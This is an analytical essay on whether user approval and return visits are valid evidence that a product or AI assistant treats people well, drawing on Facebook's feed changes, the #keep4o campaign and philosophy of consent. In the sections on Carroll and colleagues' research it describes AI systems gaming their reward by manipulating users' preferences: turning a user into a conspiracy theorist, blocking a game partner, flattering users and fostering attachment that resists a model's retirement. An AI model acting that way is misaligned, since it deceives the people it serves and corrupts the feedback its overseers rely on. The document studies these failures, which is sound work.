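Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had worked in business terms. Time spent had gone down, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. That summer, Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

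This case is difficult for people who trust return visits more than time spent as evidence of approval. Facebook had accepted a drop in time spent, and its number of daily users held up, yet many users thought the product was getting worse. But Hagey and Horwitz don't say how many users complained, or whether those who did kept coming back. A few months may also be too short for dissatisfied users to leave, and one Facebook employee predicted in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

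The documents suggest that the feeds got worse because angry posts attract comments. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care spread poorly. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that, by its social media team's estimate, the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Some of the evidence was more favorable, since users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when staff proposed in 2020 to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg said he would not launch the change if it reduced the points score for meaningful interactions by much.

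Facebook had replaced one use metric with another and named the new one after what it was supposed to measure. The points were not based on whether anyone was glad to have had the conversation.

By August 2018, Quartz was arguing that "time well spent" had turned from a social movement into a marketing strategy. Facebook and Instagram had just announced tools that showed people how long they spent in the apps, soon after Apple and Google had released similar ones, and Comcast was advertising a "Phone Cleanse". Quartz called such changes cosmetic because they did not change the business model. *Preventing Human Downgrading*, a 2019 blog post, reports that Harris's group was by then campaigning under a new phrase, "human downgrading". The post gave a more hopeful account of the screen-time tools, which were by then on over a billion phones.

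Quartz's criticism is a little unfair to Facebook, which did give up 50 million hours of use a day. But it applies to any company that rejects time spent as a measure and then replaces it with another drawn from the same usage data. OpenAI, for instance, rejects time spent but still counts return visits.

### Whose idea of time well spent?

Many people who enjoy Candy Crush will suspect that the critics just have different tastes. In the February 2018 edition of the Moment survey, the apps with the happiest users included Audible, for audiobooks, and Headspace, for meditation, while Facebook and Reddit were among those with the unhappiest. A certain kind of professional could have produced the same list from their own tastes. Harris complained in 2013 that a handful of designers, mostly white men in San Francisco aged 25 to 35, had an enormous influence on how millions of people spent their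 attention, but he was asking a similar group to use that influence differently.

Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made a political version of the accusation when he told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a "cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump videos. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the ranking change also reduced traffic to BuzzFeed and ABC News. But he was right that whoever defines healthy use gains power over what other people see.

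The critics reply that the user's own reflection sets the standard. Harris's 2015 talk proposed judging technology by people's "own values and long-term goals", and *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day* (Harris, 2017) called for technology that would help people live out the timeline they want. On this view, if a woman thinks it over and is glad that she plays Candy Crush for an hour every evening, her time is well spent, even if a designer disagrees. Moment's survey met this standard because users gave their own verdict, whereas Facebook's points did not, because the company decided how much a comment was worth.

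The reply answers the charge of snobbery, but it needs a reason to side with the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, while acknowledging that one could instead describe her as having two inconsistent sets. This choice is easy to defend for the man who is still watching videos at 2 a.m., but harder for someone who loves watching football every Sunday and says, when asked, that he ought to have read a book. He may be reporting what he thinks respectable people do, in which case his behaviour is the better guide to what he values.

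Kleinberg and colleagues point out that minimising regret would be a poor goal for a company, because people who never open an app never regret using it. A company that adopted the critics' standard would have to ask people what they wanted from the product and whether they got it. It would also have to assume that the product hadn't shaped their answers.

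## The case that approval gathered after influence cannot clear the influence

Suppose the company takes the critics' advice and sends Ruth a survey in December asking whether the assistant has treated her well. By then she has spent a year of evenings with it. She thinks the question over and answers that it has. But if the assistant's warm agreement has led her to want an adviser who takes her side, she is judging it by a standard that it gave her.

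The argument against relying on her answer has four steps:

1. A test for manipulation must tend to come out differently when manipulation has occurred.
2. Successful manipulation changes the beliefs or standards by which a user judges the AI, so that she approves of it.
3. A user whom the AI has served well also approves of it.
4. An observer should therefore expect her to approve in either case, and can't tell from her approval which case he is looking at.

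A pregnancy test that always gave a negative result would be right about most people but useless, because it would give the same result for those who were pregnant.

The second step is the most questionable, because it isn't true of all manipulation. A salesman can pressure a man into buying a car and leave him furious the next morning. The pressure changed what the man did but not his judgement, so a survey the next day would detect the manipulation. The argument applies only when the influence changes the judgement that the survey relies on.

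It also matters whether the influence changed Ruth's beliefs or her standards, because better information can correct a false belief but may not change a standard. If she approves because she takes the assistant's praise for a considered opinion, she might well change her answer if the company told her that training had rewarded agreement and asked her again. But if she now thinks that a good adviser agrees with her, she can hear the same explanation and reply that agreement is what she wants.

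Ruth's case is harder than that of the man watching videos at 2 a.m. His considered judgement was sound, but his watch time didn't reflect it. Ruth has given her considered judgement, and the doubt is about how she came to hold it.

### When approval counts against the assistant

Approval can be worse than uninformative. Take some invented figures, in which 100 of every 1,000 interactions with an assistant are manipulative. Users approve of 90% of those and of 70% of the rest, because honest help sometimes disappoints people. Then:

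approved and manipulative = 100 × 0.9 = 90

approved and not manipulative = 900 × 0.7 = 630

chance that an approved interaction is manipulative = 90 ÷ (90 + 630) = 12.5%

Users disapprove of the other 280 interactions. Only 10 of these are manipulative, or about 3.6%.

Before hearing from the user, an observer should put the chance of manipulation at 10%. He should raise it to 12.5% if she approved and lower it to 3.6% if she disapproved. A company that investigated only complaints would be checking the users least likely to have been manipulated, and would miss 90 of the 100 cases.

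The result depends on how often users approve of manipulative interactions. The table varies that rate and keeps the other invented figures the same.

| Manipulative interactions that users approve of | Chance that an approved interaction is manipulative | Chance that a disapproved interaction is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 20.6% |

Approval carries no information in the middle row and is mildly reassuring in the bottom row. A defender of the companies could say that the bottom row is the realistic one, since people resent being manipulated, though only when they notice it. But to find out which row describes its product, a company must know how users respond to manipulative interactions, so it needs a way to identify those interactions without relying on users' verdicts. Approval figures can't provide that, so a defence based on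 approval alone is circular.

Even in the top row, seven out of eight approved interactions are not manipulative. Someone who took Ruth's satisfaction with her assistant as proof that it had manipulated her would usually be wrong.

### Bob and the conspiracy feed

These figures take the amount of manipulation as given. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to offer an explanation of why an AI that a company builds to please people might end up changing them.

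Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. Such a process consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total score. When researchers use the scores to represent what a person wants, they usually assume that her wants stay fixed.

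Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she would score the AI's conduct. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. He scores the two actions very differently depending on which outlook he has:

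| | By Bob's original standards | By his altered standards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| The AI does nothing | +10 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from the paper's appendix, which gives them for a second example with the same mathematical structure.

Suppose the AI's score at each step depends on the standards Bob holds at that moment. Writing *a*ₜ for the action at step *t* and θₜ for Bob's outlook just before it, the total over *n* steps is

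moment-by-moment score = R(*a*₀; θ₀) + R(*a*₁; θ₁) + … + R(*a*ₙ₋₁; θₙ₋₁)

Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories each time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because only the first exposure is judged by his original preferences. Over two steps, showing him the theories scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead therefore scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

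Here the AI loses 100 points at the first step because the original Bob objects, and it also gives up the 10 points it would have earned by leaving him alone. But the altered Bob scores every later step, and given enough steps his scores outweigh the original Bob's.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two sets of standards, in which the AI can cause a permanent change from one to the other. If the AI can earn a higher average score after the change than the best average available without it, then the best long-term plan always includes the change. An AI that plans far enough ahead and scores well when Bob is pleased can therefore lead him to believe in conspiracies even if nobody intends it.

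Even if the altered Bob really gains 100 points at every step, the total shows that exposure is good for him overall only if 100 points mean the same thing to both Bobs, which would be very hard to establish. The paper also considers letting the original Bob increase the size of his objection in proportion to the number of steps, so that his later self can't outweigh him. But the altered Bob could then increase his own scores, and each would keep raising his numbers to outweigh the other.

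### Scoring everything by Bob's final standards

A company might hope to do better by asking Bob about the whole experience once it is over. This seems sensible, because people often judge better in hindsight. The man who watched videos until 2 a.m. will probably be a better judge of his evening at breakfast than he was at midnight.

In the model, Bob now scores every step, including the first, by the standards he holds after the last one:

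final-standards score = R(*a*₀; θₙ) + R(*a*₁; θₙ) + … + R(*a*ₙ₋₁; θₙ)

| Number of steps | Leaving Bob alone, by either method | Exposing him each time, scored moment by moment | Exposing him each time, scored by his final standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Exposure now wins even when there is only one step. The altered Bob gives 100 points to the exposure that altered him, although the original Bob scored it at −100 and would have scored all ten exposures at −1,000.

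Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence, because what Bob thought before he changed no longer affects the score. Suppose the original Bob had hated the idea ten times as much and scored the first exposure at −1,000. Under the moment-by-moment method, exposure would need 13 steps to score higher than leaving him alone. Under the final-standards method, it would still score higher after one step, by the same 90 points.

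The one restriction on this freedom is that the AI gains by changing Bob only if his later self gives higher scores than his earlier self would have. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a user clickbait, which pleases her briefly and then leaves her disillusioned with everything it recommends. Scoring by her final standards correctly favors showing her ordinary news. People judging in hindsight can therefore catch influence that leaves them dissatisfied, much as Bing's engineers expected users to give up on a search engine with poor results, but they miss influence that leaves them pleased.

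Ruth's thumbs up in March reflected the standards she held then, while her survey answers in December judge the whole year by her standards at that point. By December the assistant has had nine more months to influence her, so on this point the hurried thumbs up may be the better evidence, even though a company would normally trust the survey more because she has had time to reflect.

Carroll and colleagues think final-standards scoring resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the company trains the model to give answers like those they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, so they may prefer it because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves something out. The researchers acknowledge that the resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions. Reading one answer is unlikely to change anyone's standards, though it can easily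 change what they believe about the answer.

### The same scores for a personal trainer

In the appendix's example, a woman called Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energised and then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

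Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and each action changes her outlook in the same way as his. Nudging her is therefore the recommended action under both scoring methods, as exposing Bob was. Yet many people who object to what the AI did to Bob will think the trainer did Diana a favour. Others will find the trainer paternalistic, and Carroll and colleagues allow that she may have had every right to be left alone.

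Both Bob and Diana objected at first and were pleased afterwards. That pattern cannot be treated as proof of manipulation without condemning the trainer, or as proof of good service without excusing the conspiracy feed. To tell the cases apart, an observer needs facts that the scores leave out, such as whether the theories are true or whether Diana had been ill that week.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that if it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no general rule based only on the scores and how they change can get both cases right. They concede that this is partly because the model is incomplete, and that someone could in principle add the missing facts. But they doubt that a designer could add them all in practice, and a company that has only ratings and retention figures is even further from having them.

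### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers have met this problem in a common form of utilitarianism, which judges arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice if those wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice". His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If somebody kept the grapes from him, a utilitarian would have to say that he had lost nothing, because he didn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him on the ground that he doesn't want them.

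Elster called wants of this sort adaptive preferences. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he wrote that they could leave the utilitarian with no guidance, because if people's wants adapted without limit, "whatever we do will satisfy them". Similarly, an AI assistant that could lead its users to approve of any treatment would get top ratings whether it was flattering or blunt, so the ratings would not help its designers choose between the two.

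Elster used the term more narrowly than people often do. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Ruth's case doesn't quite fit, because candid advice is within her reach. She could ask a colleague or tell the assistant to be harsher.

Carroll and colleagues give a closer parallel to the fox, based on a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player starts out enjoying only one job, carrying finished soups to the counter. Every soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who enjoyed carrying onions would get more out of each soup. The robot can raise its score by blocking the plates until she gives up and carries onions instead. In the model, each onion she carries moves her tastes halfway towards that job, so after three onions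 it has seven-eighths of the weight in her preferences. She ends up enjoying the job the robot left her and, if asked, would say the robot was a good partner.

An assistant could have a similar effect without blocking anything. If it never criticises a plan, a user who relies on it for advice may gradually stop looking for criticism and then stop missing it.

Adapting to what is available isn't always a mistake. The preface contrasts the fox, whose wants change without his noticing, with a Buddhist who deliberately tries to want only what the world offers. Ordinary cases fall in between. A runner who ruins his knee may take up swimming and come to love it, and nobody would tell him that his enjoyment isn't real. But if a careless driver ruined the knee, the runner's enjoyment of swimming doesn't excuse the driver.

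### Consent that comes afterwards

Later approval sometimes seems to justify what one person did to another. A boy whose parents made him learn to read may be glad of it at twenty. In his early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He called this hoped-for recognition "future-oriented consent", meaning consent based on what the child will come to welcome.

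Dworkin introduced the idea as a moral limit on parents' power. It limits them only if they might lose the wager. Parents who could make a child grateful for anything would always win, so the prospect of his gratitude would no longer rule out any way of treating him.

For adults, Dworkin relied mainly on what rational people would agree to in advance. He discusses the scene in the Odyssey where Odysseus, knowing that the Sirens' song will enchant him, orders his men to tie him to the mast and to refuse any later order to release him. If Odysseus says he has changed his mind when he hears the song, his men may ignore him, because he asked them to guard against that change.

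Carroll and colleagues give a similar example about an AI assistant. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She goes back to eating fast food, entirely content and without guilt. If the company asked her, she would endorse what the assistant did, though the same conduct might have horrified her at the time of her original request.

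Alice and Odysseus left instructions that an observer can compare with their later approval. Like most users, Ruth never told her assistant how she wanted it to advise her.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gave consent after the fact a larger role. She asked when one person may coerce another for that person's own good, and based her answer on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her condition that the person must either have agreed beforehand or, afterwards, agree or be disposed to agree, on request or on receiving some relevant information.

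On its own, this condition would let a brainwasher justify the brainwashing by pointing to the consent it produced. The condition needs some restriction on where the consent came from. Van De Veer compares a further clause of Carter's account with an example of brainwashing.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders so that they will later consent to what he does to them. One reply is that their earlier opinion should count for more than their later one, but this doesn't cover children who grow up in a cult, since they may never have had an earlier opinion. Ordinary children also learn from their parents the values by which they later approve of their upbringing. If approval were worthless whenever the person approved of had shaped it, students would never be right to thank a good teacher for teaching that shaped their values.

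Chwang therefore looks at how the consent came about. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's rational faculties, whereas a pedestrian pulled back from an unsafe bridge still uses his own reason to decide whether he minded. The timing of the consent doesn't explain the difference, because consent that a brainwasher obtains beforehand is just as worthless. Chwang admits that he is vague about which causes invalidate consent.

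His account is a good defence of later consent in general, but it doesn't justify the inference from Ruth's approval. An observer who follows it must know how she came to approve before giving her approval any weight. If she now values sources because the assistant explained why they matter, and she then caught two errors by checking them, her approval deserves to count. It deserves much less weight if she values agreement because she has heard little else for a year, though she may feel just as sure of it.

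Like Simmons, Chwang separates consent from approval, but he ties consent to the attitude of not minding, by which he means giving up any right to complain or seek compensation. Ruth could therefore tell the company that she has no complaint about the year of flattery and still think it did her no good.

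## The case for taking users at their word, even after influence

Ruth could fairly ask why anyone else gets to decide whether her approval counts. She is an adult, she has thought about how the assistant treats her, and she says it treats her well. The critic answers that the assistant shaped the standards she judges it by, but her parents, teachers and friends shaped her other standards too.

People who would take users at their word reply that the critic's argument would also discredit approval that nearly everyone accepts. For example, a man might start therapy believing that his temper stops people from taking advantage of him. A year later he thinks it was costing him his friends, and he is grateful to his therapist. He would also have been grateful to a therapist who had indoctrinated him, so by the critic's reasoning his gratitude is no evidence of whether the therapy was any good.

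The argument also applies to the critic. He believes that a good adviser points out the weak spots in a plan, and he may well have learned this from an adviser who did so with his own plans. If people can't use a standard to approve of whoever or whatever taught it to them, he can't use his to approve of that adviser, just as Ruth can't use hers to approve of the assistant.

### Changes that nobody can approve in advance

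The critic might accept only approval a person gave before the influence began. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why this standard would rule out some of the most important choices people make. She asks the reader to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say they love their new lives and that no human could understand why. The reader can't know beforehand what being a vampire would be like, and becoming one would also change what he cares about.

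Paul's real-life example is having a first child. People learn what parenthood is like only by becoming parents, and their priorities change along the way. A woman who expects to dislike motherhood may be delighted with it a year later, by standards she didn't have when she was deciding. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Someone can want to discover this without approving of the result in advance.

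Paul's vampire example supports both sides. The vampires' enthusiasm is sincere, and only they have experienced being vampires, which is a reason to listen to them. But if becoming a vampire makes people enthusiastic about being one, a human can't learn from that enthusiasm whether the change would be good for him.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a more gradual change, in which people work to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A student in a music appreciation class may be bored by symphonies and suspect the fault is in her listening. She can't yet give the reasons a music lover would, but Callard thinks she can still act rationally on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only in part. If she loves symphonies two years later, she has become roughly the person she was trying to be.

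On Callard's account, an observer can look at whether a user was working towards a change, as well as whether he now approves of it. One user might ask an assistant to help him get better at taking criticism and welcome it a year later, whereas Ruth never set out to prefer agreement. But plenty of good changes happen to people who weren't trying to change, as when someone gradually comes to treasure a friend whose bluntness once offended her. So the fact that Ruth didn't aim for her new standard is a reason to look more closely at how she got it, but it doesn't show that the standard is bad.

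### Why the user's original standards are no safer

A company could still ask Ruth what she wants in her first week and hold the assistant to that answer. The appeal is that an AI can't raise its score by changing her, because her later opinions don't count. Carroll and colleagues examine this rule too. In the notation of the last section, where θ₀ stands for the standards a person starts with,

original-standards score = R(*a*₀; θ₀) + R(*a*₁; θ₀) + … + R(*a*ₙ₋₁; θ₀)

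The rule protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the company first asks, then by his standards at that point, exposing him scores +100 at each step and leaving him alone scores −100, so the AI keeps exposing him. If he lost interest, the AI would get its best score by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every few months might not help, because the AI would have kept him in the same state of mind.

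Their more ordinary example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If the company learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and trains the chatbot on those preferences, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Lock-in can also stop people from trying new things. In the cooking game, suppose again that the player starts out enjoying only carrying finished soups. On her way across the kitchen she could drop an onion into a pot, which would help the team and halve the weight she gives to carrying soups. She might then prefer a way of playing that scores worse by her original standards. A robot that follows those standards therefore has a reason to block her path to the onions.

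The rule can fail even when nobody's starting point is unhealthy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would then dislike living as a poet.

The best plan by Derek's original standards is to push him into poetry and keep him there. In the model, each step as a poet scores −10 by the standards he then holds. Suppose each step would score +10 by his original standards (an invented figure). After ten steps as a poet, the assistant's recorded score is +100, while Derek would score the same period at −100. His complaints don't affect the recorded score, because the company stopped listening to him after the first interview. The rule also fails to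 prevent influence, since the assistant changed Derek's standards while satisfying the old ones.

Derek was willing to be unhappy in order to be a poet, which one could offer in the assistant's defense. But he accepted this before he knew what the life was like, and Paul says people can't have that kind of knowledge in advance.

Carroll and colleagues also try a cautious compromise, under which an AI may follow a plan only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also forbids the personal trainer from nudging Diana, because she objects while she is tired. It would forbid much teaching and therapy for the same reason. The researchers say that in many settings doing nothing may be the only plan that passes.

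The critic therefore can't use Ruth's judgement in January to overrule her judgement in December without some reason to think the earlier one was better.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o are a harder case for the critic than Ruth, who is imaginary and whose approval amounts to one survey answer. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

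On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and the retirement took effect on 13 February (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

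OpenAI gave no headcount, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT was approaching in August 2025 would be 700,000 people, though fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week. OpenAI was treating use as a sign of what people wanted, but ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports one user's objection that the 0.1% figure was low because GPT-4o was no longer the default and was behind a paywall. This is a good objection. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model at all.

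Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, covering August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with usable text gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it. Each post could count towards two kinds of reason:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
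| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights, or the fairness of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history of work | 11% |

These figures are approximate. Wu, an independent researcher, used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and the average account posted about ten times. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are also a small and unusually committed part of GPT-4o's users.

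In Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, two researchers read all 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese- and English-speaking users, quotes one person who cried all morning and another who complained that the new version contradicted itself.

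The campaign was still going eight months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an October report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that others could run it. Another wrote that their persistence was neither delusion nor illness.

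### Two readings of the campaign

Defenders can point out that these users come much closer than Ruth to meeting the conditions for endorsement. They had tried the replacement and could compare the two. OpenAI had publicly explained in spring 2025 how an update made GPT-4o flatter people, so those who followed the news knew about the fault. They were also free to leave, since GPT-5 was the default and they had to pay to keep GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who went further and tried to recreate the model themselves.

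Critics see the campaign as a product of the model's influence. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as "people-pleasing", and OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" by comparison. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the newer models' abilities. It also relays one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. A member of OpenAI's technical staff was harsher in a post, quoted by Wu, that he later deleted: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

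People can grieve for something they have assessed rationally. A widower's grief doesn't show that he misjudged his wife. The campaigners also didn't rely on attachment alone, since 63% of the posts that gave a reason gave two kinds of reason. But the defenders claim too much, because some of the reasons aren't about how the model behaved. A user who says that OpenAI had no right to remove the model is judging OpenAI, and could say the same of a model she thought was bad for her.

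The removal may also explain some of the campaign's strength. People often fight harder for an option once someone takes it away, which psychologists call reactance. Lai found rights-based protest in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of other posts. It appeared in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of them. Language about friendship and grief was also more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice (19% against 13%), but that difference was not statistically significant. These are correlations, but they suggest that some of the anger came from how OpenAI withdrew the model. That part of the anger would be weak evidence of how the model had treated users.

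### The charge of paternalism

One campaigner in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" The campaigner was accusing OpenAI of paternalism, which means overriding a person's choices for her own good. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing in part that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. A user who says GPT-4o calmed her during a depression knows much more about that depression than an outsider who reads her account.

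The charge is most serious against a critic who treats every verdict as support for his view. If users complain, he says that the model harmed them, and if they approve, he says that it captured them. This is bad reasoning as well as bad manners. His confidence before hearing from a user has to equal a weighted average of what it would be after each possible answer:

chance of manipulation = (chance if she approves × share who approve) + (chance if she disapproves × share who disapprove)

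In the last section's invented example, 72% of users approve and 28% disapprove. The chance of manipulation is 12.5% if a user approves and 3.6% if a user disapproves, so the chance before asking is (12.5% × 72%) + (3.6% × 28%) = 10%. If approval raises the chance above 10%, disapproval has to lower it. A critic who would become more confident of manipulation whether users approve or disapprove has made a mistake, because he should have been that confident before he asked.

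He can avoid the mistake by treating users' verdicts as no evidence either way, which keeps the chance at 10% whatever they answer. That is consistent, but it means no user could ever correct him. If he were wrong about GPT-4o, thousands of people could tell him so for fourteen months without giving him any reason to reconsider.

A more modest critic can doubt a user's approval without wanting to override it. He might think a campaigner's praise is weak evidence that GPT-4o treated her well, but that OpenAI should still have let her keep using it. People are entitled to choose things that are bad for them, and OpenAI itself endorsed "treating adults like adults" when it announced the model's retirement. Mill's argument limits what a company may do to users for their own good. It also gives some reason to believe what users say, but much less about things they are badly placed to observe,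 such as whether the model would have praised any plan they showed it.

### What the critic would have to show

The critic can best answer the charge by discounting a user's approval only when he has evidence, apart from the approval itself, about how it arose. It must also be possible for that evidence to support the user. People already judge therapists this way. A patient's gratitude normally counts in the therapist's favour, but it counts for less if an investigator finds that she told the patient to stop seeing anyone who disagreed with her.

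Some evidence of this kind exists for GPT-4o. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-4o modelini yeniden emekli etti*, from the Turkish public broadcaster, reports that researchers found that the model tended to affirm users at the expense of the truth, and that lawsuits accuse it of reinforcing harmful or delusional beliefs. The findings are a reason to take the critic's suspicion seriously, but they describe the model's general tendencies, and the lawsuits contain allegations about particular people. Neither shows how the woman with the creative business came to value the model.

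Her conversations would be much better evidence if she agreed to share them. A reader could check whether GPT-4o ever told her an idea was weak, and whether it praised the ideas that later failed as warmly as those that sold. Her earliest messages might show whether she wanted a warm collaborator from the start or only after months of praise. The conversations might also show whether the model had encouraged her to distrust other advice or to think of its removal as a death.

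The user's reasons matter too, because some are easier to check than others. If she says that GPT-4o wrote better copy than GPT-5, her clients could compare samples without knowing which model wrote them. If they agreed with her, the critic would have to accept that part of her case, however much the model had flattered her. Another user's claim that GPT-4o understood him is harder to check, because a model that only agreed with him could have given him the same feeling. Even then, a friend who had seen him start going out again, or stop, would have evidence that his posts could not provide.

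## Do people keep using what they would rather be without?

Researchers can also test whether users are free enough to leave a product that their return visits count as approval. They can take the product away from its users or put a price on leaving it.

A user might want to use a product less, wish it didn't exist, or object to how it treats her. Most of the evidence concerns the amount of use or the product's existence, and only a little concerns its conduct.

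### Four weeks without Facebook

In the oldest of these experiments, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had randomly chosen Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised.

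They also reported slightly higher well-being. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the gain at 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person past about four others in a group of 100.

After the four weeks, the people who had left Facebook used it much less than the others did and put a lower price on it. They had also been a little happier without it, so their original price probably overstated its value to them. The lower price might have another explanation, which is that the break ran down what Becker and Murphy would call a stock of past use that made Facebook more rewarding. People also enjoy the piano less after a month without practice, but that month doesn't usually make them happier.

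Still, the fall in price doesn't show that they wanted to be rid of Facebook. They valued it less than before, but people are glad to have many things that are worth less to them than they once thought.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment measured how much people would cut their social media use if they could. Their definition of addiction combines the habit formation in Becker and Murphy's definition with self-control problems, in which a person plans to cut down but doesn't. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They counted all of these as social media.

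To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set an optional daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, and 89% did. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

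These results are better evidence than Moment's survey. People may tell a survey that they use their phones too much because it sounds respectable, but they have less reason to pay for a tool that will later cut them off unless they want it to. They also choose their own limits, so the researchers aren't imposing their idea of healthy use. However, the researchers guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

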